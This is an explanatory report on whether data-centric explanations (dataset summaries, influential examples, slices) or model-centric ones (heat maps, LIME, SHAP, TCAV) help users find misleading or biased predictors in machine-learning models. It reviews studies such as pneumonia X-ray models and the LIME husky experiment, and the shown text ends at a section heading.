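# Data-centric and model-centric explanations of machine-learning predictions: which help users find misleading or biased predictors

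## What misleading and biased predictors are, and two ways to explain a model

A machine-learning model predicts an outcome from input variables, called predictors, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, the words of a letter, or the pixels of an X-ray. During training, the model comes to rely on whatever went together with the outcome in the examples, which may not be what a specialist would look at. For example, a model might be trained to predict from a hand X-ray whether a child has reached puberty. If the X-rays of all the younger children carry one hospital's printed tag, the model can score well by using the tag instead of the bone. Such a model appears to perform very well on new X-rays from the same collection, but it fails when the tag no longer goes with the younger children, for instance at a hospital that prints a different tag or none. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022),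 in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately built models with this kind of fault to test whether explanations would expose it.

In this field, an explanation is a display meant to show a person why a model predicts as it does. Data-centric explanations show users data, such as summaries, similar cases, influential training examples, or groups of errors. Model-centric explanations show what the model uses to make predictions. Researchers disagree about which family helps people find bad predictors, partly because they use some terms differently, so this section defines the terms first.

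### Misleading predictors and biased predictors

The hospital tag is a misleading predictor. Its link to the outcome comes from an accident in the data and fails elsewhere.

The effect can be large. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images counted as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on these two collections combined. AUC measures how reliably a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on both collections reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

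To check that the hospital was behind this, the team drew training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model scored 0.739 on the two hospitals' images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are rough because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the model relied on the hospital more when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia in the training set.

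The model in a later study, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The team then tested it on patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, sex, pain and recent falls, and on hospital factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the order. The AUC fell to 0.52, no better than chance. Another group's model for the same task kept an AUC of 0.99 under similar matching, though that test matched patients on fewer variables.

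A misleading predictor reflects a spurious correlation, which is an association in the training data with no meaningful connection to the task. A common example is a model that tells cows from camels by the background, because most photographs show cows on grass and camels in deserts. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea formally. Each training example has a label *y* (cow) and may also have an attribute *a* (grass) that does not determine the label. The spurious correlation is the association between *y* and *a*. Each combination of label and attribute forms a group, such as cows on grass or cows on sand. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples, so a model can do well on average but badly on cows on sand, because there are few of them.

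A biased predictor makes a model's predictions differ between groups of people without justification. Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions, and the model counts years out of work heavily against applicants. If most people with such gaps are mothers, and the gaps have little to do with how well someone does the job, the model unfairly disadvantages women.

Here sex is the protected attribute, a characteristic on which the decision should not depend. The employment gap is a proxy for sex because the two are correlated. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) gives names and the languages people speak at home as further examples. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) requires not only correlation but also that using the variable in a decision can lead to indirect discrimination. Usage is not settled, and *What is Proxy Discrimination?*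 (2022) surveys the definitions and concludes that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. It also notes that proxies matter in practice because a model can reconstruct the protected attribute from other variables even after the attribute is deleted from the data.

Misleading and biased predictors call for different checks. Testing a model in a new place should, in principle, reveal a misleading predictor, but a biased predictor may pass that test everywhere. As *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out, when the outcome is associated with a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association. High accuracy therefore doesn't rule out bias. A predictor can also be both misleading and biased.

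### Reliance and warrant

To find a misleading or biased predictor, a user must judge whether the model relies on it and whether that reliance is warranted. The user can get either judgment wrong while getting the other right.

Establishing that a model relies on a particular feature is harder than it looks. In the pneumonia study, heat maps highlighted a small metal token that technicians place on the patient, visible in the corner of the image. The heat maps came from a separate model that Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, and they inferred that a pneumonia model *could* use the token. The case has since become a standard example of a pneumonia model that does use it. Bell and Wang (2024) describe it that way in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, and Ye and colleagues give a similar version. The token was also not necessary for identifying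 the hospital, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an image were each enough to do so with near certainty. A heat map can also correctly show where a model attends without showing which feature it uses there. The experiments on eye photographs in *Mask of Truth* showed that a glaucoma model could attend to the correct region while using the wrong feature within it.

Statistics does not settle whether relying on a predictor is warranted. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. By that standard the link between the tides and the brightness of the night is spurious, since the moon causes both, yet Bell and Wang observe that someone might predict the tide from the light fairly well. Machine-learning researchers mostly apply other standards. Across 287 papers, Bell and Wang found objections to correlations that fail on new data in 44%, to correlations irrelevant to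 the task in 36%, to harmful ones in 28% and to ones that a human would not use in 18%. Only 4% used the causal standard. A paper could count in more than one category.

The standards can conflict. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tube would find collapsed lungs in any hospital where doctors treat them this way, so the correlation generalises. But the model would be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need the diagnosis do not have the tube yet. People can only notice this problem if they know what a chest tube is for.

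Model-centric explanations mainly help show whether a model relies on a predictor. For example, a heat map that highlights the hospital tag is imperfect evidence that the model uses it. Data-centric explanations mainly help users judge whether that reliance is warranted. A table that breaks down the X-rays by tag and age group would show that the tag is associated with younger children in this collection, and the viewer could then ask why. Zech and colleagues found that models could separate Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays without error, but they learned one likely reason only by going through the images by hand. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. This inspection revealed a suspicious predictor but did not establish that the pneumonia model used it.

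A similar division applies to proxies. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* distinguishes two elements, proxy capacity and proxy use. On a natural reading, proxy capacity is a property of the data (whether a variable can stand in for race), and proxy use is a property of the model (whether it uses the variable that way).

Neither kind of explanation can establish on its own that a predictor is misleading. No heat map or table contains the information that a printed tag has nothing to do with bone growth, so the user has to know it already. Adebayo and colleagues write that domain expertise is needed to decide whether a signal is spurious. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) give a similar reason for involving healthcare experts in repairing models, which is that identifying "potentially misleading and biased predictors" requires such knowledge.

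### What counts as data-centric

Researchers usually distinguish data-centric from model-centric explanations by the part of the system each explanation addresses, as *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) does. This distinction is hard to apply. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, score each input variable's contribution to a prediction, which is called feature attribution. Most authors who use these labels call both methods model-centric, but Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*, call them data-centric and reserve "model-centric" for explanations derived by formal logic from the trained model.

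Sorting explanations by the underlying computation works no better. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares scores for input features, training examples and internal parts of a model, such as single neurons. All three kinds of score rely on largely the same techniques. For example, the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, divides a team's result among its members by averaging what each one adds to every possible subset of the others. Researchers have applied it to features, training examples and neurons.

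This report therefore classifies explanations by what the user sees. An explanation is data-centric if it consists of data, and model-centric if it consists of statements about what the model uses, in the form of scores, rules, concepts or internal features. This suits the question because participants in user studies see an explanation but mostly never learn how it was computed. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, likewise separate how an explanation is generated from what information the user will see.

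Three hard cases test the definition.

Influence scores estimate how much each training example affected a given prediction. In the simplest version, one computes the gradient of the model's error on the training example, meaning the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise that error fastest, and does the same for the new case. The score is the dot product of the two:

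score(*j*, *x*) = ∇L(*x*ⱼ) · ∇L(*x*)

A large positive score means training on example *j* also pushes the model toward a lower error on *x*. Although all of this happens inside the model, the user sees training X-rays ranked by influence, so the explanation is data-centric.

Concept tests, by contrast, require example data but are model-centric, because they measure how strongly a model's prediction depends on a concept. To find out whether an animal-recognition model relies on stripes, an analyst collects pictures with and without stripes, finds the direction in the model's internal activity that separates them, and measures how often a step in that direction raises the score for "zebra".

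Slices are subsets of data on which a model does unusually badly, ideally subsets with one describable property, such as cows on sand. Developers usually look for them in held-out data, which the model did not see in training, because errors on training data are a poor guide to errors in use. The definition of data-centric explanations used here includes slices because the user looks at a group of cases. Definitions tied to the *training* data, such as the one in *EXMOS*, would exclude them. Slices also contain some information about the model, since its errors determine which cases are selected, and so do influence scores. Both therefore provide a little evidence about reliance as well as warrant.

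These differences matter when comparing studies. Of the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 58 showed users feature importance and 20 showed data-centric explanations. The review puts similar cases and other examples in a separate category, so its count of 20 is lower than it would be under the broader definition.

### Local and global explanations

Both model-centric and data-centric explanations can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the whole model or dataset. A heat map over one child's X-ray is a local model-centric explanation, while a ranking of the predictors that matter most across all patients is a global one. Among data-centric explanations, a set of three earlier patients who resemble the present one is local, and a chart of the ages in the training set is global.

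Whether an explanation is local or global affects what a user can find. A misleading predictor is a regularity across many cases, and a local explanation shows it only if the user opens a case that contains it. For example, a heat map cannot highlight a tag on an X-ray that does not have one. Global explanations avoid this problem, but because they average across cases, they may rank a proxy low even if it decides the outcome for a small group of applicants.

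### What the studies measure

A report that an explanation "helped" can refer to at least four outcomes. The user may have detected a fault in the model, identified its cause, repaired the model, or come to trust it more or less.

Detecting a fault, finding its cause, repairing it and changing a user's trust can easily happen separately. In the pneumonia study, the test in Indiana detected a fault but did not identify its cause. Equalising the pneumonia rates largely removed the gap between the hospitals, which amounts to a repair, although nobody had established whether the signal came from tokens, scanners or image compression. Trust is even less closely tied to the others. A user can lose confidence in a sound model because its heat maps look untidy, or gain confidence in a faulty one because its explanations look professional.

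Only measures of whether users detect the fault and whether they name its cause show directly which explanations help them find misleading or biased predictors. Successful repair is indirect evidence, because users can improve a model by cleaning data without noticing the predictor that caused the problem. A change in users' trust is evidence only if it tracks the model's actual quality.

Most user studies of explanations have not measured whether they help people find misleading or biased predictors. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) sorted 97 user studies by outcome. They list 31 that measured trust and 15 that measured detection of undesired behaviour, which they treat as one aspect of usability. There is even less direct evidence in healthcare. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 50 studies in which explanations supported decisions about patients,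 three in which they were used to improve the model, and one in which experts audited a model and could remove problematic parts of it.

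## The case for showing what the model uses

A dataset can contain many spurious correlations, and a model trained on it may learn only some of them. Someone who studies only the data can identify these correlations but needs evidence about the model to find out which ones it learned. This is the strongest argument for model-centric explanations.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heat maps to find a classifier that relied on a misleading cue. They compared two models trained on a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs, in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a small line of text near the edge. One model was a deep neural network, and the other was an older kind of classifier built on Fisher vectors, which summarise small image patches statistically. Both did well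 on the test photographs. To make the heat maps, the team passed the score for "horse" backwards through each model and divided it among the pixels. The network's heat map covered the horse and rider, while the older classifier's covered the corner with the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened the older classifier's prediction considerably and left the network's almost unchanged. When the team pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

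A table of tags by category would have exposed the correlation, but it would have been the same table for both models.

A model may not rely on a feature even when that feature perfectly predicts the label. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. In one version the caption always named the right object, so a network could have classified every image from the caption alone. To see which the networks had used, the team tested them on pictures without captions. For cabs, the networks had relied more on the picture than on the caption, however reliable the captions were. For cucumbers, they had relied sometimes on one and sometimes on the other.

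### How the methods work

The gradient map is the oldest of the common methods for images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes how fast the score for a class changes when each pixel changes slightly. The size of this derivative sets the pixel's brightness in the map. For colour images, the paper uses the largest value across the colour channels. The whole map takes one backward pass through the network.

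Such maps tend to be noisy, so many people use Grad-CAM, a coarser variant that works on a late layer of the network, where each channel responds to some larger pattern. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the method averages the gradient over each channel to get that channel's weight, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps only the positive part. Enlarging the result to the size of the image gives a smooth heat map.

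LIME needs no access to the model's interior. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain one prediction at a time, as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with random parts missing. In an image, a missing patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
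4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which parts are present, using only a handful of parts and giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The fit minimises Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², where *f*(*z*) is the model's score for copy *z*, *g*(*z*′) is the linear formula's estimate from the parts present, and π(*z*) is the copy's weight, based on its closeness to the original case. The user sees the parts and their coefficients. The coefficients are valid only near this case.

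A surrogate applies the same idea to the whole model. An analyst runs the model on many cases and trains a decision tree to reproduce the model's predictions, not the true outcomes. Each path through the tree can be read as a rule, such as "if the image has a tag, predict that the child has not reached puberty". The rules are only as good as their fidelity, meaning how often the tree and the model agree. Ribeiro and colleagues preferred local explanations because a simple formula rarely fits a complex model everywhere. If-then rules can also explain single predictions, as they do in Anchors, one of the tools that Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*.

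SHAP scores predictors with the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the prediction that the model would give if nothing about the case were known, and they divide the gap between this base value and the actual prediction among the predictors. The score of predictor *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

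where *F* is the set of all predictors, the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the predictors in *S* are known. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the subset. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the predictors in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The score is therefore the average change in the output when *i* joins, over all orders of joining.

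Suppose a model estimates the risk of a disease from X-rays. It gives 0.1 to an image with neither a hospital tag nor a lesion, 0.7 with only the tag, 0.5 with only the lesion and 0.9 with both. For an image with both, each feature's score is the average amount it raises the output over the two orders in which the features can be added to the baseline of 0.1. The tag raises the output by 0.6 (from 0.1 to 0.7) when added first and by 0.4 (from 0.5 to 0.9) when added after the lesion, so its score is 0.5. The lesion raises it by 0.4 when added first and by 0.2 when added second, so its score is 0.3. The scores add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. From these scores, a user can see that the tag contributed more than the lesion did.

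Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent predictor gets zero, and a predictor's score never falls when the model changes so that the predictor contributes at least as much in every combination. They also showed that LIME's linear fit returns Shapley values under one choice of weights. The number of subsets of predictors doubles with each added predictor, but a weighted regression can estimate the scores without trying them all.

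All these methods score parts of the input, and a pixel or a patch may mean little to a user. Concept tests, such as the earlier one for stripes and zebras, avoid this problem. In TCAV, the version that Kim and colleagues devised, a linear classifier learns to separate one layer's activity for striped things from its activity for random pictures. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary, *v*, points towards "striped". For each zebra picture *x*, the sensitivity to the concept is

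*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

where *a*(*x*) is the layer's activity and *h* turns that activity into the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

Any set of pictures yields a direction, which may be meaningless. The team therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from 0.5. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one test. The results for two widely used image classifiers included a strong link between the concept "female" and the class "apron". TCAV still depends on someone thinking of the right concept. Newer tools such as sparse autoencoders are designed to remove this limit by extracting directions from the network without a list of concepts.

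### What users found with explanations

The best-known evidence that such displays help people comes from the LIME paper. To build a bad model on purpose, Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and trained a logistic regression classifier on features from an early layer of a pretrained image network. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

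The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the model misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent judges read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

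| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row matters most here because it shows how many users named the cause. The rise from 12 to 25 is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues describe no control group that looked at the ten pictures twice without explanations, and a second look, after a question about how the model works, might have helped on its own. Nearly half the students had already named snow from the pictures and predictions alone, although all of them had also offered other guesses. The fault was also very easy to see. The study shows that trained people can recognise a conspicuous misleading predictor when a display points to it, which is less than many later accounts imply. *Towards Explainable Artificial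 Intelligence* (2019), for instance, cites a finding that "current deep neural networks" separate wolves from huskies mainly by snow. The classifier in the LIME study relied on snow because its makers had chosen the photographs to produce that result.

Two other experiments in the same paper used a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages, partly by relying on words from message headers. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. A second version, trained after the team removed many such words, scored lower on the messages (88.6%) and higher on the web pages (69.0%).

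Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations from both versions side by side, along with the messages, and asked which version would do better in the real world. With every explanation method tested, most workers chose the better version, even though the other had higher held-out accuracy. In another experiment, crowd workers with no training in machine learning deleted words they thought irrelevant. The retrained classifiers improved on the web pages after a total of about eleven minutes of work per classifier. Neither experiment had a group that saw only the messages, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the same data without noticing the problem.

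### Missed and invented reliance

A local explanation can miss a model's reliance on a tag when the image has no tag. In the X-ray example, when an image with only the lesion is compared with one that has neither lesion nor tag, the explanation assigns 0.4 to the lesion and 0 to the tag. Yet the same model adds 0.4 or more to its output when a tag is present.

An explanation of an image can also omit a predictor that the image contains. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its one input goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map shows no reliance on the only input the model uses. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance. With a baseline of 0, the average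 gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. LIME can also miss a predictor. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a label that no set of patches can explain because the colour is everywhere.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The limit applies to methods whose scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline prediction, and which treat each predictor separately whenever the model does. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of reading these scores is guaranteed to work better than guessing when a user wants to know whether small changes in one predictor affect the model's output near a given case.

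The reason is easiest to see with a single predictor, where the score must equal the prediction minus the baseline prediction. If a model predicts a risk of 0.3 at both age 40 and age 60, age gets a score of zero for a 60-year-old compared with a 40-year-old baseline, whether the risk is level around 60 or rising steeply. In the team's experiments on eight standard datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients almost always performed about as well as guessing. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

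The theorem concerns guarantees over all possible models and small changes in predictors that can take many values, so it does not cover a tag that is either present or absent. The image experiments also treated single pixels as predictors, whereas people look for regions. Even so, a score of zero does not prove that the model ignores a predictor. If a tag raises the output by 0.4 on images without a lesion and lowers it by 0.4 on images with one, the two effects cancel, and the tag's Shapley value is zero on an image with both the tag and a lesion.

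The opposite error is to see reliance that isn't there, and either the method or the reader can cause it. Kim and colleagues showed 50 crowd workers pictures from the caption experiment with two kinds of gradient-based map, and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The maps led workers to the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The workers were very confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones. The study didn't test whether people would read TCAV scores better. Adebayo and colleagues later measured how often attribution maps raise false alarms about sound models.

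Defenders of model-centric explanations have a good reply to both errors. They can treat an attribution as a hypothesis and test it by changing the input. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this by cutting and pasting parts of images, and their conclusion about the horse tag rests more on that test than on the heat map. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect reliance on a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

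However, people can test a feature directly only if they already suspect it, and reading heat maps may not lead them to it. The neural network that had passed the horse test also had a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the borders of photographs to make them square, and the network used the padding to recognise aeroplanes, whose pictures mostly have plain blue sky at the edges. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand. They found it only when a program grouped similar heat maps and the aeroplane pictures fell into sharply separate clusters. Changing the padding then strongly changed the network's output.

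### Compared with what?

Every score in the X-ray example depends on the choice of "neither" as the baseline. If the baseline is instead an image with a tag and no lesion, for which the model gives 0.7, the same formula yields different results:

| Image explained | Baseline | Tag's score | Lesion's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and lesion | Neither | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tag and lesion | Tag only | 0 | 0.2 |
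| Lesion only | Neither | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lesion only | Tag only | −0.5 | 0.3 |

With the tagged baseline, the fault no longer shows on the tagged image but does show on the clean one, where the missing tag lowers the output. So the fault is hidden on clean images only under some baselines. Those are the usual baselines for images, because blacking out or greying pixels never adds a tag. SHAP for tabular data fills in absent values from a background sample of real cases. If half of that sample had only the tag and half had neither, the tag would score −0.25 on the clean image.

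Background samples can also make explanations unstable, because repeated runs with different samples can produce different explanations of the same prediction by the same model (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026). Methods can disagree even when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally, and they call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. There is also no neutral test for choosing the best method. A common test deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the prediction falls, but *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods depends on what replaces the deleted pixels.

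Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that researchers should report theirs alongside every heat map. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives a similar reply. It applied one method to one network with two baselines, got two different pictures, and concluded that "neither picture is wrong", since each answers a different question. This is a fair defence for an analyst who knows which question to ask. For example, an analyst worried about a tag can compare the image with the same image minus the tag. But a user who receives a finished heat map usually cannot choose the baseline and may not know that there was one.

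### Whether the reliance is warranted

A score of 0.5 for a tag looks the same as a score of 0.5 for a lesion. The usual reply is that people can judge which of the two a model should rely on, but only once they know what it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. An explanation that listed the ID among the reasons for a prediction would alert almost anyone to the problem.

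Specialists can suggest how to correct a model when the explanation uses their own terms. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often rated mild cases as moderate. The concept scores showed that a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease counted towards the mild grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this aneurysm less weight for that grade.

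This reply is weaker when the predictor's name doesn't make the right judgment obvious. *cc-Shapley* (2026) constructs a diabetes example in which high values of one variable get negative scores, as if they protected against the disease. The negative link comes from collider bias, in which two variables that both influence a third become associated when an analysis takes the third into account. A reader could easily mistake the score for a medical finding. A counterexample in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also shows that a zero score for a protected attribute does not rule out bias, because the model may use a proxy for that attribute.

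Users can also know that a model relies on a feature without knowing how it came to do so. The students in the husky study could see from the highlighted patches that snow mattered, but they did not see the 20 training photographs that explained why.

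## The case for showing what the model learned from

Anyone who looks through the 20 training photographs in the husky study can see that only the wolves stand in snow, which explains the classifier's errors.

Many faults begin in the data. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model learned to recognize the hospital because pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in the other's. A hiring model that penalizes applicants for employment gaps may have learned this from recruiters who did the same. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) mentions a language tool that learned from news articles to associate doctors with men and nurses with women.

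People who have never trained a model can also judge data more easily than model-centric explanations. A nurse only needs to know about patients to notice that a medical dataset contains nobody over 60, or a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms, whereas a user has to know which baseline a SHAP score assumes to read it correctly. User studies support this argument fairly well for single records and missing groups, but much less for correlations, which matter most for finding misleading predictors.

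### Summaries of a dataset

Anik and Bunt designed a dataset summary for people who use a system rather than build it. They started from datasheets, a form of documentation that Gebru and colleagues had proposed for developers. They kept the parts that seemed relevant to users and arranged them as questions and answers in five categories. Anik's master's thesis, also titled *Data-Centric Explanations* (2020), gives sample questions for each:

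| Category | Examples of what users can look up |
|---|---|
| Collection | How many records there are, and who collected them |
| Demographics | How gender and race are distributed |
| Recommended usage | What the dataset suits, and where nobody should use it |
| Potential issues | Known errors, and whether the data are sensitive |
| General information | When the dataset came out, and any updates since |

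In a formative study, researchers interviewed 17 people about a prototype. Only two were machine-learning experts. Nine did not know that machine-learning systems could have fairness problems, and one reasoned that a program should be fair because computers are accurate. Still, 11 of the 17 traced such problems to careless data collection or gaps in the data. One pointed out that if 10% of a society is non-white, a face-recognition system trained on pictures from that society has much less data about those people.

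Fourteen participants thought the prototype covered enough to be helpful, while three found it shallow. Both experts worried that the public would not understand it, and one feared that a list of known issues would make people complain whether or not the system was fair. Anik and Bunt then lengthened most of the answers and dropped three questions about the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance because participants had rated them as not very useful.

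The main evaluation had 27 participants: nine with some training in machine learning, eight with a background in computing or engineering only, and ten with neither. Each read about four imaginary systems and browsed a dataset summary for each one. The summaries for a system that recommends bail decisions and one that recognises facial expressions contained red flags, such as small samples, lopsided demographics and known errors. Those for a university admissions system and a speech recognition system described fairly balanced data. After each scenario, participants rated the system, with these median scores:

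| Measure (range of scale) | Balanced data | Data with red flags |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6–42) | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Fairness of its training (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.0 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three levels of expertise, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. Four of the nine experts worried that the summaries would be more useful to people with machine-learning training, but none of the other participants did.

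In interviews, 18 of the 27 participants named demographics as the most influential category, and 12 said it gave them a clear picture of potential biases. Anik and Bunt had meant the admissions dataset to look relatively balanced, but one expert noticed that most applicants came from Canada and predicted that the model would favour Canadians.

Participants' trust thus moved in the right direction, but the study's design makes it unclear how much of the change came from the summaries. The same two systems always had the red flags, and people may trust a program that recommends bail decisions less than one that recognises voices, whatever its data. No group rated the systems without summaries. Five participants said that being given an explanation was enough to make them trust the systems more. Above all, no scenario had a working model behind it, so the study could not test whether anyone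 found a bad predictor.

In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (2024), Anik and Bunt had 39 people critique an automated hiring system. Some read about its training data as a continuous story and the others in question-and-answer form. The format affected what the critiques emphasised and how accurate they were. In an informal online summary, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, Anik adds that readers of the story connected several issues and reasoned about the system as a whole, while users of the question format were more precise but looked up only what they already suspected. If that is right, a summary that users must query has the same weakness as testing a model directly, because both depend on the user already suspecting a problem.

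More detail does not clearly solve this problem. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) tested short and detailed summaries with 32 participants. The detailed ones took more mental effort, but participants preferred them and reported more trust and better understanding. Their companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), warns that participants may have understood less than they felt they did. Participants read some parts of the detailed summaries and overlooked others. The accuracy of their critiques was a weak measure of their understanding, since people drew different but defensible conclusions from the same facts.

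### Missing groups, wrong labels and correlations

Charting each variable separately can reveal a missing group but not a spurious correlation. Suppose a collection has 200 hand X-rays, 100 with a hospital tag and 100 from younger children. The tag might appear on 50 images in each age group, or all 100 tagged images might come from the younger children. The chart of tags and the chart of ages look the same in both cases. Only a table that crosses the two variables shows whether the tag is harmless or a perfect but misleading predictor of age. Someone has to choose which variables to cross, and 50 variables form 1,225 pairs.

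Users can still miss bias when they see the training records themselves. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Sundar and a colleague ran three online experiments with 769 people, using a mock system for recognising emotions in faces. In some versions, all the happy faces in the training data were white and all the unhappy ones were Black. Others left out a racial group. The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. Penn State's account, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, reports that most participants noticed no bias in any of the three experiments. Black participants were more likely to notice it, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. People did respond when they saw the system make more mistakes on one group's faces.

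The question required participants to notice the pattern in the photographs and to conclude that the system would treat some people unfairly. Some participants may have done only the first. But a user has to do both to find a biased model.

Wrong labels are easier to see than a link between race and emotion, because a wrong label is visible in a single photograph and the link is visible only across many. In an earlier experiment with 430 people, reported in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed participants a sample of labelled faces from a similar mock system. When some happy faces were labelled "sad" and some sad faces "happy", participants rated the training data as less credible than when the labels matched the faces. The difficulty of seeing a pattern across many photographs may also explain why Anik and Bunt's participants did better with missing groups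 than Chen and Sundar's, since a bar chart of race gives the counts and shows which characteristic to consider.

### The nearest training cases

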